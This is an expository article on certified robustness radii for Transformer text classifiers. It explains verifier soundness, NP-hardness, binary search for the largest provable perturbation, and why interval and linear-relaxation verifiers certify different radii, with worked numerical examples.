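# Certified radii for text classifiers: how the largest provable perturbation is found, averaged and compared

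## What a certificate for a text classifier says

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam, or favourable or unfavourable review. Most are now neural networks, and small edits, sometimes just replacing one word with a synonym, can change their answers. Testers can search for such edits, but failing to find any doesn't prove that none exist, because there are too many to try. Neural network verification looks for a proof instead. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a set of inputs and tries to prove that the prediction is the same for every input in the set. A successful proof is called a certificate. The set usually contains everything within some distance of the original input, and the largest distance at which a given verifier succeeds is the certified radius. Researchers rank verifiers by this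 radius.

### From a sentence to a margin

A network computes with numbers, so it first looks up each word's vector, called its embedding, in a table. A sentence of n words becomes a list of n embeddings, x₁ to xₙ. Many models split rare words into pieces, called tokens, and look those up instead. Related words tend to have nearby embeddings, though this depends on the training. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses one embedding that captures little beyond whether a word is emotionally positive or negative.

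Many published radii for text are for Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A Transformer passes the list of vectors through layers of self-attention, which replace the vector at each position with a weighted mixture of information from all positions. The network computes the weights from the vectors themselves, so a change to one word can affect every position after a single layer. The classifiers that Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) verified in *GaLileo* then keep only the output vector at the first position and apply a linear layer to it, which yields one score per class.

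Zhang and colleagues used small models, with 3 to 12 layers and vectors of 128 to 512 numbers. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced CROWN-BaF, the first verifier for Transformers, and used models with at most three layers. It left out large pretrained models such as BERT because they were too hard to verify tightly. Both teams also simplified the networks' normalisation layers, because the standard version loosens the bounds a verifier can compute.

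Two datasets recur in this work. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains sentences and phrases from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative, with 67,349 for training. Yelp contains reviews of restaurants and other businesses, labeled the same way, with 560,000 for training.

The classifier predicts the class with the highest score, but the size of the lead also matters for robustness. The margin measures this lead as the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a favourable review gets 3.1 for "positive" and 1.1 for "negative", the margin is 2. A margin below zero means the prediction is wrong.

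### The claim to be proved

A certificate covers a stated collection of altered inputs, the perturbation set, and nothing outside it. Shi and colleagues build theirs by choosing a set P of word positions and a size ε. The embedding at each chosen position may move to any point within distance ε of where it started. All other embeddings stay put. An altered sentence x′₁, …, x′ₙ therefore belongs to the set when

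‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε for every i in P, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every other i.

Each chosen word can move anywhere within an ℓp ball of radius ε, whose shape depends on the norm. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, ℓ2 is the straight-line length, and ℓ∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate. The limit ε applies to each chosen word separately, so changing one word does not reduce how far another can move.

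The claim to be proved is that the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation set is above zero. If it is, the correct class wins at every point of the set. The claim concerns one network and one instance, meaning one sentence together with the positions that may change. It also concerns points in space, nearly all of which are the embedding of no word at all, so how such a region relates to real edits is a separate matter. (Some certificates avoid embedding distance altogether and count changed words or characters.)

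### Sound, complete and incomplete

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim. It is complete if, given enough time, it also proves every true claim and finds a counterexample to every false one. An incomplete verifier may give up on a true claim, so a result of "unknown" doesn't show that the claim is false.

The scoring rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) show how much specialists value soundness. In this annual contest, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. PyRAT's developers describe their entrant as sound, and as complete for networks built from the simple operation ReLU. But every instance has a time limit, and a complete verifier that runs out of time gives the user no answer, just as an incomplete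 one might. The contest's sentence-classification benchmark was tiny, with about 4,000 parameters and 30 input numbers.

A sound method can also have an unsound implementation. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks, most of them image-style models on synthetic data, and planted 206 counterexamples that standard attacks could not find. Three well-known verifiers wrongly certified instances that had these counterexamples. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, shared a software library that mishandled one type of pooling layer, and its developers have since fixed the bug. A 2023 version of the third, Marabou, certified 90% of the planted instances on one small vision Transformer and 100% on another, and the cause is still unknown. So "certified" in a results table means that a program reported a proof, and a bug in the program can make that proof invalid.

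### Why exact verification is hard

Finding a network's smallest margin would be easy if the network contained only linear operations. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proves that the time needed would then grow only polynomially with the size of the network for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls. Nonlinear operations make the problem harder. The simplest common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is linear again, and a linear program can find the smallest margin for that pattern. But k ReLUs have up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, an early complete verifier, worked on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 10⁹⁰ patterns. Their algorithm could ignore many of the ReLUs in practice, but this isn't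 guaranteed in general.

Katz and colleagues also stated that the problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired it. The version of their argument given here starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem. The task is to decide whether the variables in a logical formula made of three-term clauses can be set to true or false so that every clause has at least one true term.

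1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each of the v variables.
2. For each variable, use two ReLUs to compute the distance of its input from ½. This is at most ½, and equals ½ only at 0 or 1.
3. For each clause, add up its terms (x for a variable, 1 − x for a negated one), subtract the sum from 1, and apply a ReLU. With inputs of 0 and 1, the result is zero exactly when some term is true.
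4. Let the output be the total from step 2 minus the total from step 3. It never exceeds v/2, and it reaches v/2 only where the inputs spell out a solution of the formula.

This argument extends easily to robustness. If the margin of a two-class classifier is v/2 minus the output, it stays above zero for all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the formula has no solution. Those inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point whose coordinates are all ½. A verifier that was always fast and always right could therefore solve 3SAT, and every other problem in NP, quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

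Wurm places the robustness question in the class co-NP because a failure has a short witness (an on-off pattern that leads to a wrong answer). Nobody knows of a witness for robustness that is always short. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves hardness even for ReLU networks only four neurons wide, and for networks six neurons wide with the common smooth activations. Transformers also contain exponentials, in the softmax function that sets the attention weights. Wurm notes that with exponential-like operations, an exact answer might be as hard to get as a solution to Tarski's exponential function problem, which may have no algorithm at all.

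Even approximating the true radius is hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the true radius for ℓ1 distance, where n is the number of neurons. These are worst-case results, so a fast verifier may still come close on a particular network.

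Verifiers for Transformers are therefore incomplete. They compute a provable lower bound on the smallest margin, usually by replacing the nonlinear steps with linear bounds, and issue a certificate when that lower bound is positive.

### Three radii

Fix a network, an instance and a norm. Three distances are then worth keeping apart.

The exact radius is the distance to the nearest perturbation that changes the prediction, and it does not depend on any verifier. Weng and colleagues call it the minimum adversarial distortion, while La Malfa and colleagues call it the maximal safe radius.

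The certified radius is the largest ε at which a given verifier proves the prediction unchanged, and one finds it by running the verifier at different values of ε. A different verifier may give a different certified radius for the same network.

The attack radius is the distance to a perturbation known to change the prediction. Shi and colleagues found it by trying every word in the vocabulary at one position and taking the closest word that flipped the label.

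Their order follows from the definitions:

certified radius ≤ exact radius ≤ attack radius.

If a sound verifier succeeds at ε, no perturbation within ε changes the label, so the certified radius cannot exceed the exact radius, which is the distance to the nearest label-changing perturbation. The distance to any known label-changing perturbation is an upper bound on the exact radius. The first bound requires a sound verifier, since a buggy one can report a "certified" radius larger than the exact radius.

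La Malfa and colleagues illustrate the order with replacements for the word "strange". "Odd" lies inside the certified radius, so swapping it in cannot change the prediction. "Timeless" lies between the certified radius and the attack radius, so the two radii don't determine whether it would flip the prediction.

### A linear example

For a linear margin one can compute the exact radius by hand. Suppose that one word may move, that its embedding has two coordinates, and that changes d₁ and d₂ in those coordinates produce the margin

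2 + 3d₁ + 4d₂.

The original sentence has margin 2, and the weight vector is (3, 4). An adversary wants to push the margin down as far as a budget of ε allows. The worst it can do is

2 − ε‖(3, 4)‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm with index q, called the dual of the ℓp norm, gives the most that the margin can change per unit of distance. Setting the worst margin to zero gives the exact radius, 2 divided by the dual norm.

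| Distance measured by | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Exact radius | Move that brings the margin to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞: max(3, 4) = 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2: √(9 + 16) = 5 | 2/5 = 0.4 | (−0.24, −0.32) |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1: 3 + 4 = 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | (−2/7, −2/7) |

Under ℓ1, the adversary puts the whole perturbation into the more sensitive coordinate. Under ℓ∞, it can move both coordinates by the full amount, so it needs a smaller ε. At exactly these distances the two classes tie, and the proof holds at every smaller ε. The classifier is the same in all three rows, so a radius of 0.5 in ℓ1 and one of 0.286 in ℓ∞ describe the same decision boundary, and the larger number does not mean the model is more robust.

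If a second word with the same weights can also be perturbed, each word can reduce the margin by up to 5ε under ℓ2, so the worst-case margin becomes 2 − 10ε and the radius drops to 0.2. Shi and colleagues' verifier first bounds the whole Transformer by linear functions, then applies this formula as its last step, with one term per perturbed word.

The example also shows how the certified, exact and attack radii can differ for the same word in the same sentence. In the ℓ2 row, the exact radius is 0.4. A crude verifier might replace the round ball with the square that encloses it. This verifier is sound because whatever holds on the square also holds on the ball. But the square includes corners outside the ball, and the proof fails once ε reaches 2/7, so the certified radius is about 0.286. A crude attack might move only the first coordinate. It would have to move that coordinate by 2/3 to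 bring the margin to zero, so the attack radius is about 0.667.

### When the certified radius is taken for the exact one

The literature does not always keep these terms apart. Zhang and colleagues define the "certified radius" as the maximum ε for which the predicted class is the same throughout the ball. This is the exact radius, because the definition does not involve a verifier.

Their own results show that they did not measure the exact radius. For a six-layer Transformer of width 256 trained on Yelp, with ℓ2 distance, they report an average certified radius of 0.0054 by CROWN-BaF and 0.012 by GaLileo. A model has only one average exact radius over a given set of words. If that were 0.0054, GaLileo would be certifying false claims. The two figures are consistent if they are lower bounds. The average exact radius is then at least 0.012, and CROWN-BaF could prove less than half of that.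 The certified radius should therefore be defined as the maximum ε for which a given verifier *proves* the condition.

Treating certified radii as exact does no harm when comparing two verifiers on one model, since the larger sound bound is the better one, but it misleads when comparing models. In the experiments of Shi and colleagues on Yelp, with one perturbed word and ℓ2 distance, the average certified radius fell from 0.483 for one layer to 0.149 for two and 0.072 for three. If these were exact radii, the three-layer model would be nearly seven times as fragile as the one-layer model. However, the average attack radii were 1.005, 1.103 and 1.090, with no such decline. The exact average for the three-layer model lies between 0.072 and 1.090, so it could be lower or higher than that of the one-layer model. The fall in the certified averages could come entirely from the verifier, which has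 more nonlinear steps to bound in a deeper network.

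## Searching for the largest radius a verifier can prove

One run of a verifier tests a single ε, so finding a certified radius usually requires a search over many runs. The faster, incomplete verifiers need this search, but some exact methods don't. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) solves a single optimisation problem whose answer is the maximum radius, for Transformers that use sparsemax, a piecewise linear substitute for softmax.

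Binary search is the usual way to find the largest radius a verifier can prove. *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2021), a set of slides by one of the developers of CROWN-BaF, gives it as the method for finding the largest verifiable region. Shi and colleagues mention it only in passing, without giving a starting value or a number of steps. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), whose verifier is built on the CROWN-BaF code, includes the full algorithm in an appendix and cites Shi and colleagues for the search.

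### Doubling, then halving

The algorithm keeps an interval with a lower end and an upper end.

1. Set the lower end to 0 and the upper end to 0.01.
2. Run the verifier at the upper end. If it succeeds, move the lower end up to that value, double the upper end, and repeat this step. If it fails, go on to step 3.
3. Run the verifier at the midpoint of the interval. After a success the midpoint becomes the new lower end, and after a failure it becomes the new upper end.
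4. Repeat step 3 a fixed number of times, then return the lower end.

Suppose a verifier has a threshold of 0.37 on some instance, meaning that it succeeds at every ε below 0.37 and fails from 0.37 upward. The doubling phase succeeds at 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32, then fails at 0.64. These seven queries (runs of the verifier at one ε) leave the interval from 0.32 to 0.64, which eight bisections then narrow.

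| Query | ε tested | Result | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.48 | failure | 0.32 to 0.48 |
| 9 | 0.40 | failure | 0.32 to 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.36 | proof | 0.36 to 0.40 |
| 11 | 0.38 | failure | 0.36 to 0.38 |
| 12 | 0.37 | failure | 0.36 to 0.37 |
| 13 | 0.365 | proof | 0.365 to 0.37 |
| 14 | 0.3675 | proof | 0.3675 to 0.37 |
| 15 | 0.36875 | proof | 0.36875 to 0.37 |

The search returns 0.36875, and the final interval is 0.00125 wide. Trying every multiple of 0.00125 in turn would have taken 296 queries for the same precision.

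Fifteen queries is also about what researchers use in practice. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report an average of roughly 15 per instance in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*. They tested each model on 50 or 60 instances, so each average radius took about 750 to 900 queries.

### How precise the answer is

If the threshold r is above 0.01, the doubling phase ends with an interval from L to 2L, where L is below r and 2L is at or above it. This interval has width L, and t bisections shrink it to L/2ᵗ. Since L is smaller than r, the returned value falls short of r by less than r/2ᵗ. With eight bisections, the error is below 0.4% of r, whether r is 0.02 or 20.

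This guarantee does not hold when the threshold is below 0.01. The first query then fails, so the interval runs from 0 to 0.01, and its width after t bisections is 0.01/2ᵗ regardless of the threshold. The table shows the results of eight bisections at different scales.

| Threshold | Queries before bisection | Starting interval | Final width | Width as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
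| 2.87 | 10 | 2.56 to 5.12 | 0.01 | 0.35% |
| 0.37 | 7 | 0.32 to 0.64 | 0.00125 | 0.34% |
| 0.0103 | 2 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.000039 | 0.38% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0 to 0.01 | 0.000039 | 3.9% |
| 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 0 to 0.01 | 0.000039 | over 9,000,000% |

These sizes are realistic. Huang and colleagues report average radii of about 2.87 in ℓ1 distance on a one-layer SST model and 0.0103 in ℓ∞ on a three-layer Yelp model. The last row is a radius Shi and colleagues report for interval bound propagation (IBP), a fast and loose verifier, on their three-layer Yelp model.

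For a verifier with that last threshold, the search returns a certified radius of exactly zero through the first 24 bisections. The 24th tests 0.01/2²⁴, or about 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is still too large. The 25th tests about 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ and succeeds, but this radius is still about 30% too low. Shi and colleagues must have started well below 0.01 or bisected far more than eight times to get a number this small. Liu and colleagues leave the number of bisections as a parameter and give no value for it.

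The number of bisections is therefore part of the experimental protocol, at least when some radii are tiny. A reported zero could mean that the verifier can prove nothing, that the search stopped too early, or that a small positive radius was rounded to zero, since Shi and colleagues print some certified radii as 0.000. A simple fix for the search would be to keep halving the upper end after a failure at 0.01 until the verifier succeeds, and only then start counting bisections. The relative error would then be the same at every scale. For a threshold of 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, this means 25 halvings before the bisections begin, which takes little time with a verifier as fast as IBP.

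The precision of the search also affects which verifier wins a comparison. Two verifiers that go through the same search are tested on the same grid of values, so they get exactly the same radius if their thresholds lie in the same final interval. Huang and colleagues count how often each of three verifiers achieves the largest radius, and count no winner when the best two tie. On their one-layer SST model with ℓ2 distance, only 31 of the 50 instances had a winner. Some of the 19 ties may be real, because the methods are related and can produce nearly identical bounds, but a few more bisections might have broken others.

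### When a larger ε succeeds after a smaller one fails

Binary search relies on monotonicity, meaning that a verifier that succeeds at one ε also succeeds at every smaller ε. Robustness itself is monotonic. For example, a ball of radius 0.2 lies inside the ball of radius 0.3 around the same point, so if no point in the larger ball changes the prediction, no point in the smaller one does. A verifier need not be monotonic, because it computes new bounds at each ε and may compute them differently.

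It does hold for IBP, which computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, because widening the range going into a layer never narrows the range coming out.

Linear relaxation behaves less regularly as ε grows, because the verifier has to choose which lines to use as bounds. When a ReLU's input z can be negative or positive, the lines y = 0 and y = z both stay below the ReLU, so either is a valid lower bound. Shi and colleagues follow a common rule and use y = 0 if the range of z extends further below zero than above it, and y = z otherwise. As ε grows, the side on which the range extends further can change, and the lower bound then jumps from one line to the other.

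A small network shows how this breaks monotonicity. Let one embedding coordinate change by d, where d lies between −ε and ε, and let

z = d − 1 + ReLU(2d − 1), margin = 0.5 + ReLU(z) − z.

Suppose the margin is ReLU(z) − z + 0.5. ReLU(z) is never less than z, so the margin never drops below 0.5 and no perturbation of any size can change the prediction. A verifier that uses the line y = 0 as its lower bound on ReLU(z) can only prove that the margin is at least 0.5 − z, which is negative once z can exceed 0.5. If it uses y = z instead, the z terms cancel and it proves a margin of at least 0.5.

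| ε | Range of z | Line below ReLU(z) | Proven lower bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1.8 to 0.4 | y = 0 | 0.1 | proof |
| 1 | −2 to 1 | y = 0 | −0.5 | failure |
| 1.28 | −2.28 to 1.84 | y = 0 | −1.34 | failure |
| 1.6 | −2.6 to 2.8 | y = z | 0.5 | proof |

This verifier succeeds below about 0.833, fails from there up to 1.5, and succeeds again at every larger value. A doubling search that starts at 0.01 succeeds at 0.64 and fails at 1.28, then closes in on 0.833. If the search starts at 0.1, it goes from 0.8 to 1.6, skipping the range where the verifier fails, and keeps doubling forever.

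The example is artificial and does not show how often real Transformers behave this way. Some parts of a verifier also do not jump. CROWN-BaF, for instance, bounds the products inside self-attention with a fixed formula. For a product xy with x between a and b and y between c and d, its upper bound exceeds the true product by (x − a)(d − y), and widening either range never shrinks this gap. The rule-based verifier of Liu and colleagues chooses between this formula and its mirror image according to the ranges. This tightens many bounds but introduces the jump into the attention layers too.

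The returned radius is still valid if the verifier is not monotone. The algorithm raises the lower end only after a proof, so it returns either zero or an ε at which the verifier succeeded. That proof covers the whole ball, including all smaller balls, even if a fresh run at some smaller ε would fail. However, after a failure at ε the search discards all values above ε, which may include some that a non-monotone verifier could have proved. The returned radius therefore has a failure just above it, within the precision of the search, but it may not be the largest radius the verifier can prove. Testing a few larger values after the search ends would catch some of these cases and require only a few more queries.

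### Verifiers that optimise their bounds

Newer verifiers adjust their lines for each query instead of fixing them by a rule. They start from initial slopes, compute the lower bound on the margin, and use gradient descent to raise it. Once the bound is positive, the proof is complete and the verifier can stop. If the bound stays negative, someone has to decide when to give up, and that decision affects the certified radius.

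Liu and colleagues plot the bound from their optimising verifier, o-BuFFeT, over 1,000 steps for three Yelp problems. The bound turns positive after about 100 steps in one problem and after about 800 in another, which CROWN-BaF could not prove. With a limit of 500 steps, the second problem would count as a failure, and a search that included this query would try a smaller radius next instead of a larger one.

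Liu and colleagues do not state the step limit they used in the radius search, but their timings suggest that it was low. O-BuFFeT took 33.5 to 96.9 times as long as CROWN-BaF. One optimisation step takes about as long as one CROWN-BaF run, so they infer that o-BuFFeT needed about that many steps on average. A failed query runs to the limit, and 5 of the 15 queries in the worked example above fail. If that proportion is typical, an average of 97 steps implies a limit of at most about 290, even if the successful queries took no steps. The search would then miss a proof that needs 800 steps, so the real thresholds of o-BuFFeT may be higher than the radii in the paper.

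O-BuFFeT's bound also depends on the slopes it starts from. In the plotted runs it started from random slopes, and in the 100-step problem it needed about 600 optimisation steps to overtake the bound CROWN-BaF computes without optimisation. If it stops earlier, its bound is weaker than CROWN-BaF's. This may be why it certified a smaller radius than CROWN-BaF on one instance, although it can choose the same slopes. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from CROWN-BaF's slopes in future work.

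Huang and colleagues start one of their two verifiers close to CROWN-BaF's bounds. In theory, this verifier should never do worse than CROWN-BaF, but its optimisation problem is non-convex, so gradient descent can miss better solutions. On a one-layer SST model with ℓ1 distance, CROWN-BaF gave the largest radius on 22 of 50 instances, against 21 for the new verifier. Running both methods and accepting a proof from either would be safer, since one sound proof is enough.

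With random starts, a verifier can also fail at an ε where a second attempt would succeed. How much this lowers the returned radius depends on when it happens. Suppose the verifier in the worked example fails this way at 0.36, on query 10. The remaining five bisections all succeed, and the search returns 0.35875 instead of 0.36875. If the failure happens at 0.04 instead, during doubling, the search cannot return more than 0.04, about a ninth of what the verifier could prove.

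Time limits cause the same problem as step limits, and they also make the result depend on the hardware. A faster machine completes more steps before the deadline and may report a larger radius for the same verifier and model. The search also spends most of its effort at radii where the verifier is likely to reach these limits. Huang and colleagues note that the computation gets disproportionately harder as ε approaches the true maximum safe radius. Bisection converges on the verifier's own threshold, which is at or below that radius, and in the worked example the last six queries are all within 0.01 of this threshold. An optimising verifier has little slack there and may need many steps to find a proof.

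### What a search costs

A verifier with fixed rules uses about the same amount of computation for every query on an instance, so the total for a search is proportional to the number of queries. An optimising verifier uses more computation when a query fails, so it is better to approach the threshold from below. The doubling phase does this, and in the worked example it produced six proofs and only one failure.

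Huang and colleagues report that on three-layer networks, one query at a fixed radius took up to 100 seconds with their verifiers and up to 21 seconds with CROWN-BaF. A search of 15 queries could therefore take 25 minutes with their verifiers and about 5 minutes with CROWN-BaF. Searching all 60 Yelp instances with one of their verifiers and one norm would take at most 25 hours.

Liu and colleagues report average times that appear to cover the whole search for one instance. These are their figures for SST. TinyBERT is a compact pretrained model with four layers.

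| Model | CROWN-BaF (seconds) | o-BuFFeT (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 5.77 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 14.70 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 101.72 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 973.50 |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 | 281.07 |

The rule-based verifier took only 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as CROWN-BaF. The two papers report very different times for CROWN-BaF, but one gives a mean of roughly one second per search and the other a maximum of 21 seconds per query, and they used different models and machines.

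Even at these speeds, researchers can run few instances. Liu and colleagues ran 140 instances on the six-layer SST model at 973.5 seconds each, or about 38 hours in total. Each word position needs its own search, so covering a 30-word review one word at a time takes about 450 queries. Huang and colleagues drew their 60 Yelp instances from 20 reviews.

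## Why different verifiers prove different radii

Two verifiers can return very different radii for the same instance, even when they use the same search. For a one-layer Yelp model with one perturbed word and ℓ2 distance, Shi and colleagues report an average certified radius of 0.483 with CROWN-BaF and 0.00031 with IBP. Both verifiers are sound and compute a lower bound on the smallest margin, but they lose different amounts of precision between the embeddings and the margin. Most later verifiers reduce that loss at one particular kind of step.

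### Intervals

IBP computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron from the previous layer's bounds. Suppose a layer's inputs have midpoints m and half-widths r. If the layer multiplies by a matrix W and adds a vector b, its outputs have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For an increasing function such as ReLU, IBP applies the function to both ends of the interval.

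Interval bound propagation (IBP) is fast, but it bounds each neuron separately and ignores that two neurons can depend on the same input. Suppose one embedding coordinate changes by t, where t lies between −ε and ε, and two neurons p and q both equal t. A margin of 1 + p − q is then always 1. IBP uses only the ranges of p and q, so its lower bound allows for the impossible case where p = −ε and q = ε. That bound is 1 − 2ε, so IBP cannot certify the prediction once ε reaches 0.5.

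IBP loses much more precision when layers are wide. For example, a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the width of Shi and colleagues' models, can preserve all ℓ2 distances with every weight equal to 1/16 or −1/16. An ℓ2 ball of radius ε then keeps its radius through any number of such layers. But the absolute values of the weights in each row add up to 256/16 = 16, so IBP multiplies the half-widths of its intervals by 16 at every layer, from ε at the input to 65,536ε after four layers.

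Real Transformers show the same effect. These are Shi and colleagues' average radii over 10 test sentences per dataset, with one word perturbed and the perturbation measured in ℓ2 distance.

| Dataset | Layers | IBP | CROWN-BaF | CROWN-BaF divided by IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | about 1,600 |
| Yelp | 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | about 680,000 |
| Yelp | 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | about 100 million |
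| SST | 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | about 1,700 |
| SST | 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | about 830,000 |
| SST | 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | about 260 million |

Each extra layer costs IBP a factor of several hundred or more, while CROWN-BaF loses a factor of between 1.4 and 3.3.

IBP also gives the same radius for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on each of these models. It starts by enclosing the ball in a box, and the balls of radius ε in all three norms have the same enclosing box. CROWN-BaF uses the ball's shape. On the one-layer Yelp model, its average radius is 1.809 for ℓ1, 0.483 for ℓ2 and 0.043 for ℓ∞.

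### Linear relaxation

A linear-relaxation verifier bounds each neuron's value from below and above with linear functions of the perturbed embeddings. In the small example, p and q both have the exact bound t, so the margin is 1 + t − t = 1 and the proof succeeds at every ε.

To turn a linear lower bound W·x + b into a number, the verifier takes its smallest value over the ball around the original embedding x₀:

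W·x₀ + b − ε‖W‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The formula for the largest value of an upper bound has a plus sign before the last term. The same calculation gave 2 − 5ε in the earlier linear example. The verifier needs it for intermediate neurons as well as for the final margin, because the lines it chooses around a nonlinear function depend on the range of that function's input. It handles each nonlinear step as follows.

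1. Find linear bounds on the step's input in terms of the embeddings.
2. Turn them into a numerical range with the formula above.
3. Choose lines that bound the nonlinear function over that range.
4. Substitute those lines into the bounds for later neurons. For a lower bound, use the lower line where the coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative.

Linear bounds on a nonlinear function become looser as its input range widens. For a ReLU with inputs from −r to r, the upper line passes through both endpoints and lies r/2 above the true value at zero. For the exponential function, CROWN-BaF uses the line through the endpoints as the upper bound and a tangent as the lower bound. For inputs from −0.3 to 0.3, the upper line is 0.045 too high in the middle and the tangent is 0.05 too low at the right end.

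When the input to the exponential ranges from −3 to 3, the upper line gives 10.07 at the midpoint, where the true value is 1. The lower line, a tangent, must stay positive because softmax later divides by a sum of exponentials, so CROWN-BaF places the point of tangency near the left end. At the right end, the tangent gives only 0.81, while e³ is about 20.1.

Layer normalisation shows how one loose step can make the final bound very loose. The standard version divides by a standard deviation, which is computed from squares. When the range of a value includes zero, the linear lower bound on its square is zero. The lower bound on the standard deviation can then be close to zero, which makes the bound on the quotient huge. When Shi and colleagues removed the division from the one-layer Yelp model, the average certified ℓ2 radius rose from 0.019 to 0.483, while accuracy barely changed (91.7% to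 91.5%). The attack radius fell, so the gain probably came from easier verification rather than a more robust model.

*DROWN* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) gets tighter ranges by doing the calculation twice. One pass uses the line y = 0 below every ReLU whose input can be negative or positive, and the other uses y = z. Both passes are sound, so at each neuron DROWN keeps the higher of the two lower bounds and the lower of the two upper bounds. It then uses this narrower range to choose the lines for both passes in the next layer. This takes about twice as long as a single pass.

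DROWN would succeed at every ε in the non-monotone example from the discussion of binary search, because its second pass proves a margin of at least 0.5 whenever the ReLU's input can take either sign. But it tries only two settings for the whole network, so neither pass uses y = 0 at one neuron and y = z at another, even if the best bound needs that combination.

### Why attention is hard

In a feed-forward network, every nonlinear function has a single input, but self-attention also multiplies uncertain quantities together. At each position, the network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The attention score of position j for position i is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add to 1, and the output at position i is the weighted sum of all the values.

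Changing one word can alter queries, keys and values, so both factors in these products may be uncertain. For a 32-word sentence and vectors of 256 numbers, one layer computes 32 × 32 × 256 = 262,144 products for the scores and as many again for the weighted sums. A single perturbed word affects only some of these factors in the first layer, but Huang and colleagues point out that it affects every position from the second layer on.

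### Planes around a product

Let x lie between a and b, and y between c and d. The simplest linear bounds on xy come from multiplying two quantities that cannot be negative. Since x − a and y − c are both at least zero, so is their product, and expanding it gives

xy ≥ cx + ay − ac.

Likewise, (x − a)(d − y) ≥ 0 gives

xy ≤ dx + ay − ad.

For x in [1, 3] and y in [2, 4], CROWN-BaF bounds the product xy below by the plane 2x + y − 2 and above by the plane 4x + y − 4.

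| Point (x, y) | Lower plane | Product | Upper plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 2) | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| (3, 4) | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| centre (2, 3) | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The lower plane falls short of the product by (x − a)(y − c), so its largest gap is (b − a)(d − c), the product of the two interval widths, which is 4 here. The average gap over the rectangle and the gap at the centre are both a quarter of this, or 1. The upper plane has the same largest, average and centre gaps. Shi and colleagues prove that no other plane on the same side of the product has a smaller average gap.

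If both intervals are halved in width, to [1.5, 2.5] and [2.5, 3.5], the gap at the centre falls from 1 to 0.25. The widths entering the first attention layer are proportional to ε, so doubling ε quadruples each gap there. These gaps add up because each attention score is a sum of products, 64 per attention head in Shi and colleagues' main models.

The next layer starts from ranges that contain both the real effect of the perturbation and the slack from the previous layer, and multiplies them again. As a rough illustration, suppose each layer turns a range of width w into one of width w + w². Over three layers, a width of 0.1 grows to 0.11, 0.122 and 0.137, while a width of 1 grows to 2, 6 and 42. Because wide ranges grow so much faster, the verifier must start from a smaller ε in a deeper network to keep the final bound positive.

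### Choosing a better plane

The planes above start from the corner where x is lowest. Starting from x = b instead gives the planes dx + by − bd below the product and cx + by − bc above it. This second pair has the same average gap, and Shi and colleagues noted that either choice minimizes it. CROWN-BaF always uses the first pair.

The choice matters because x and y are rarely independent. Suppose both depend on one coordinate t between −1 and 1, with x = 2 + t and y = 3 − t. Their ranges are still [1, 3] and [2, 4], but x is high exactly when y is low. Their product is 6 + t − t², which never exceeds 6.25. The upper bounds are as follows.

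| Upper bound on xy | As a function of t | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | none | 12 |
| CROWN-BaF plane | 7 + 3t | 10 |
| Mirror plane | 7 − t | 8 |
| Half of each plane | 7 + t | 8 |
| A quarter CROWN-BaF plane, three quarters mirror plane | 7 | 7 |
| True product | 6 + t − t² | 6.25 |

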